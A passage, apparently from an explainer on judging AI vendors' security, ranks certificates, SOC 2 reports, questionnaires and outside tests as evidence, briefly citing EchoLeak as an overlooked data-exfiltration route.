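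ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports are near the top of the table, among the weaker evidence, because even if every auditor is honest and careful, customers can still wrongly assume that a certificate covers the model. The last row is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how the model responds to hostile text, though EchoLeak showed how easily a team can overlook a route by which data can leave.

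Several pieces of evidence can also be wrong for the same reason. If a vendor copies its questionnaire answers from its SOC 2 report, the answers repeat any errors in the copied material and give the customer no independent evidence. An outside test adds more because it is done by different people, who make different mistakes.

The order would change if the customer wanted to know whether the vendor promptly removes former employees' access to its servers. The customer can't test that from outside, but an auditor can check it fairly well by comparing a sample of departure dates with the dates the accounts were closed. A careful SOC 2 Type 2 report would therefore be among the best evidence available.
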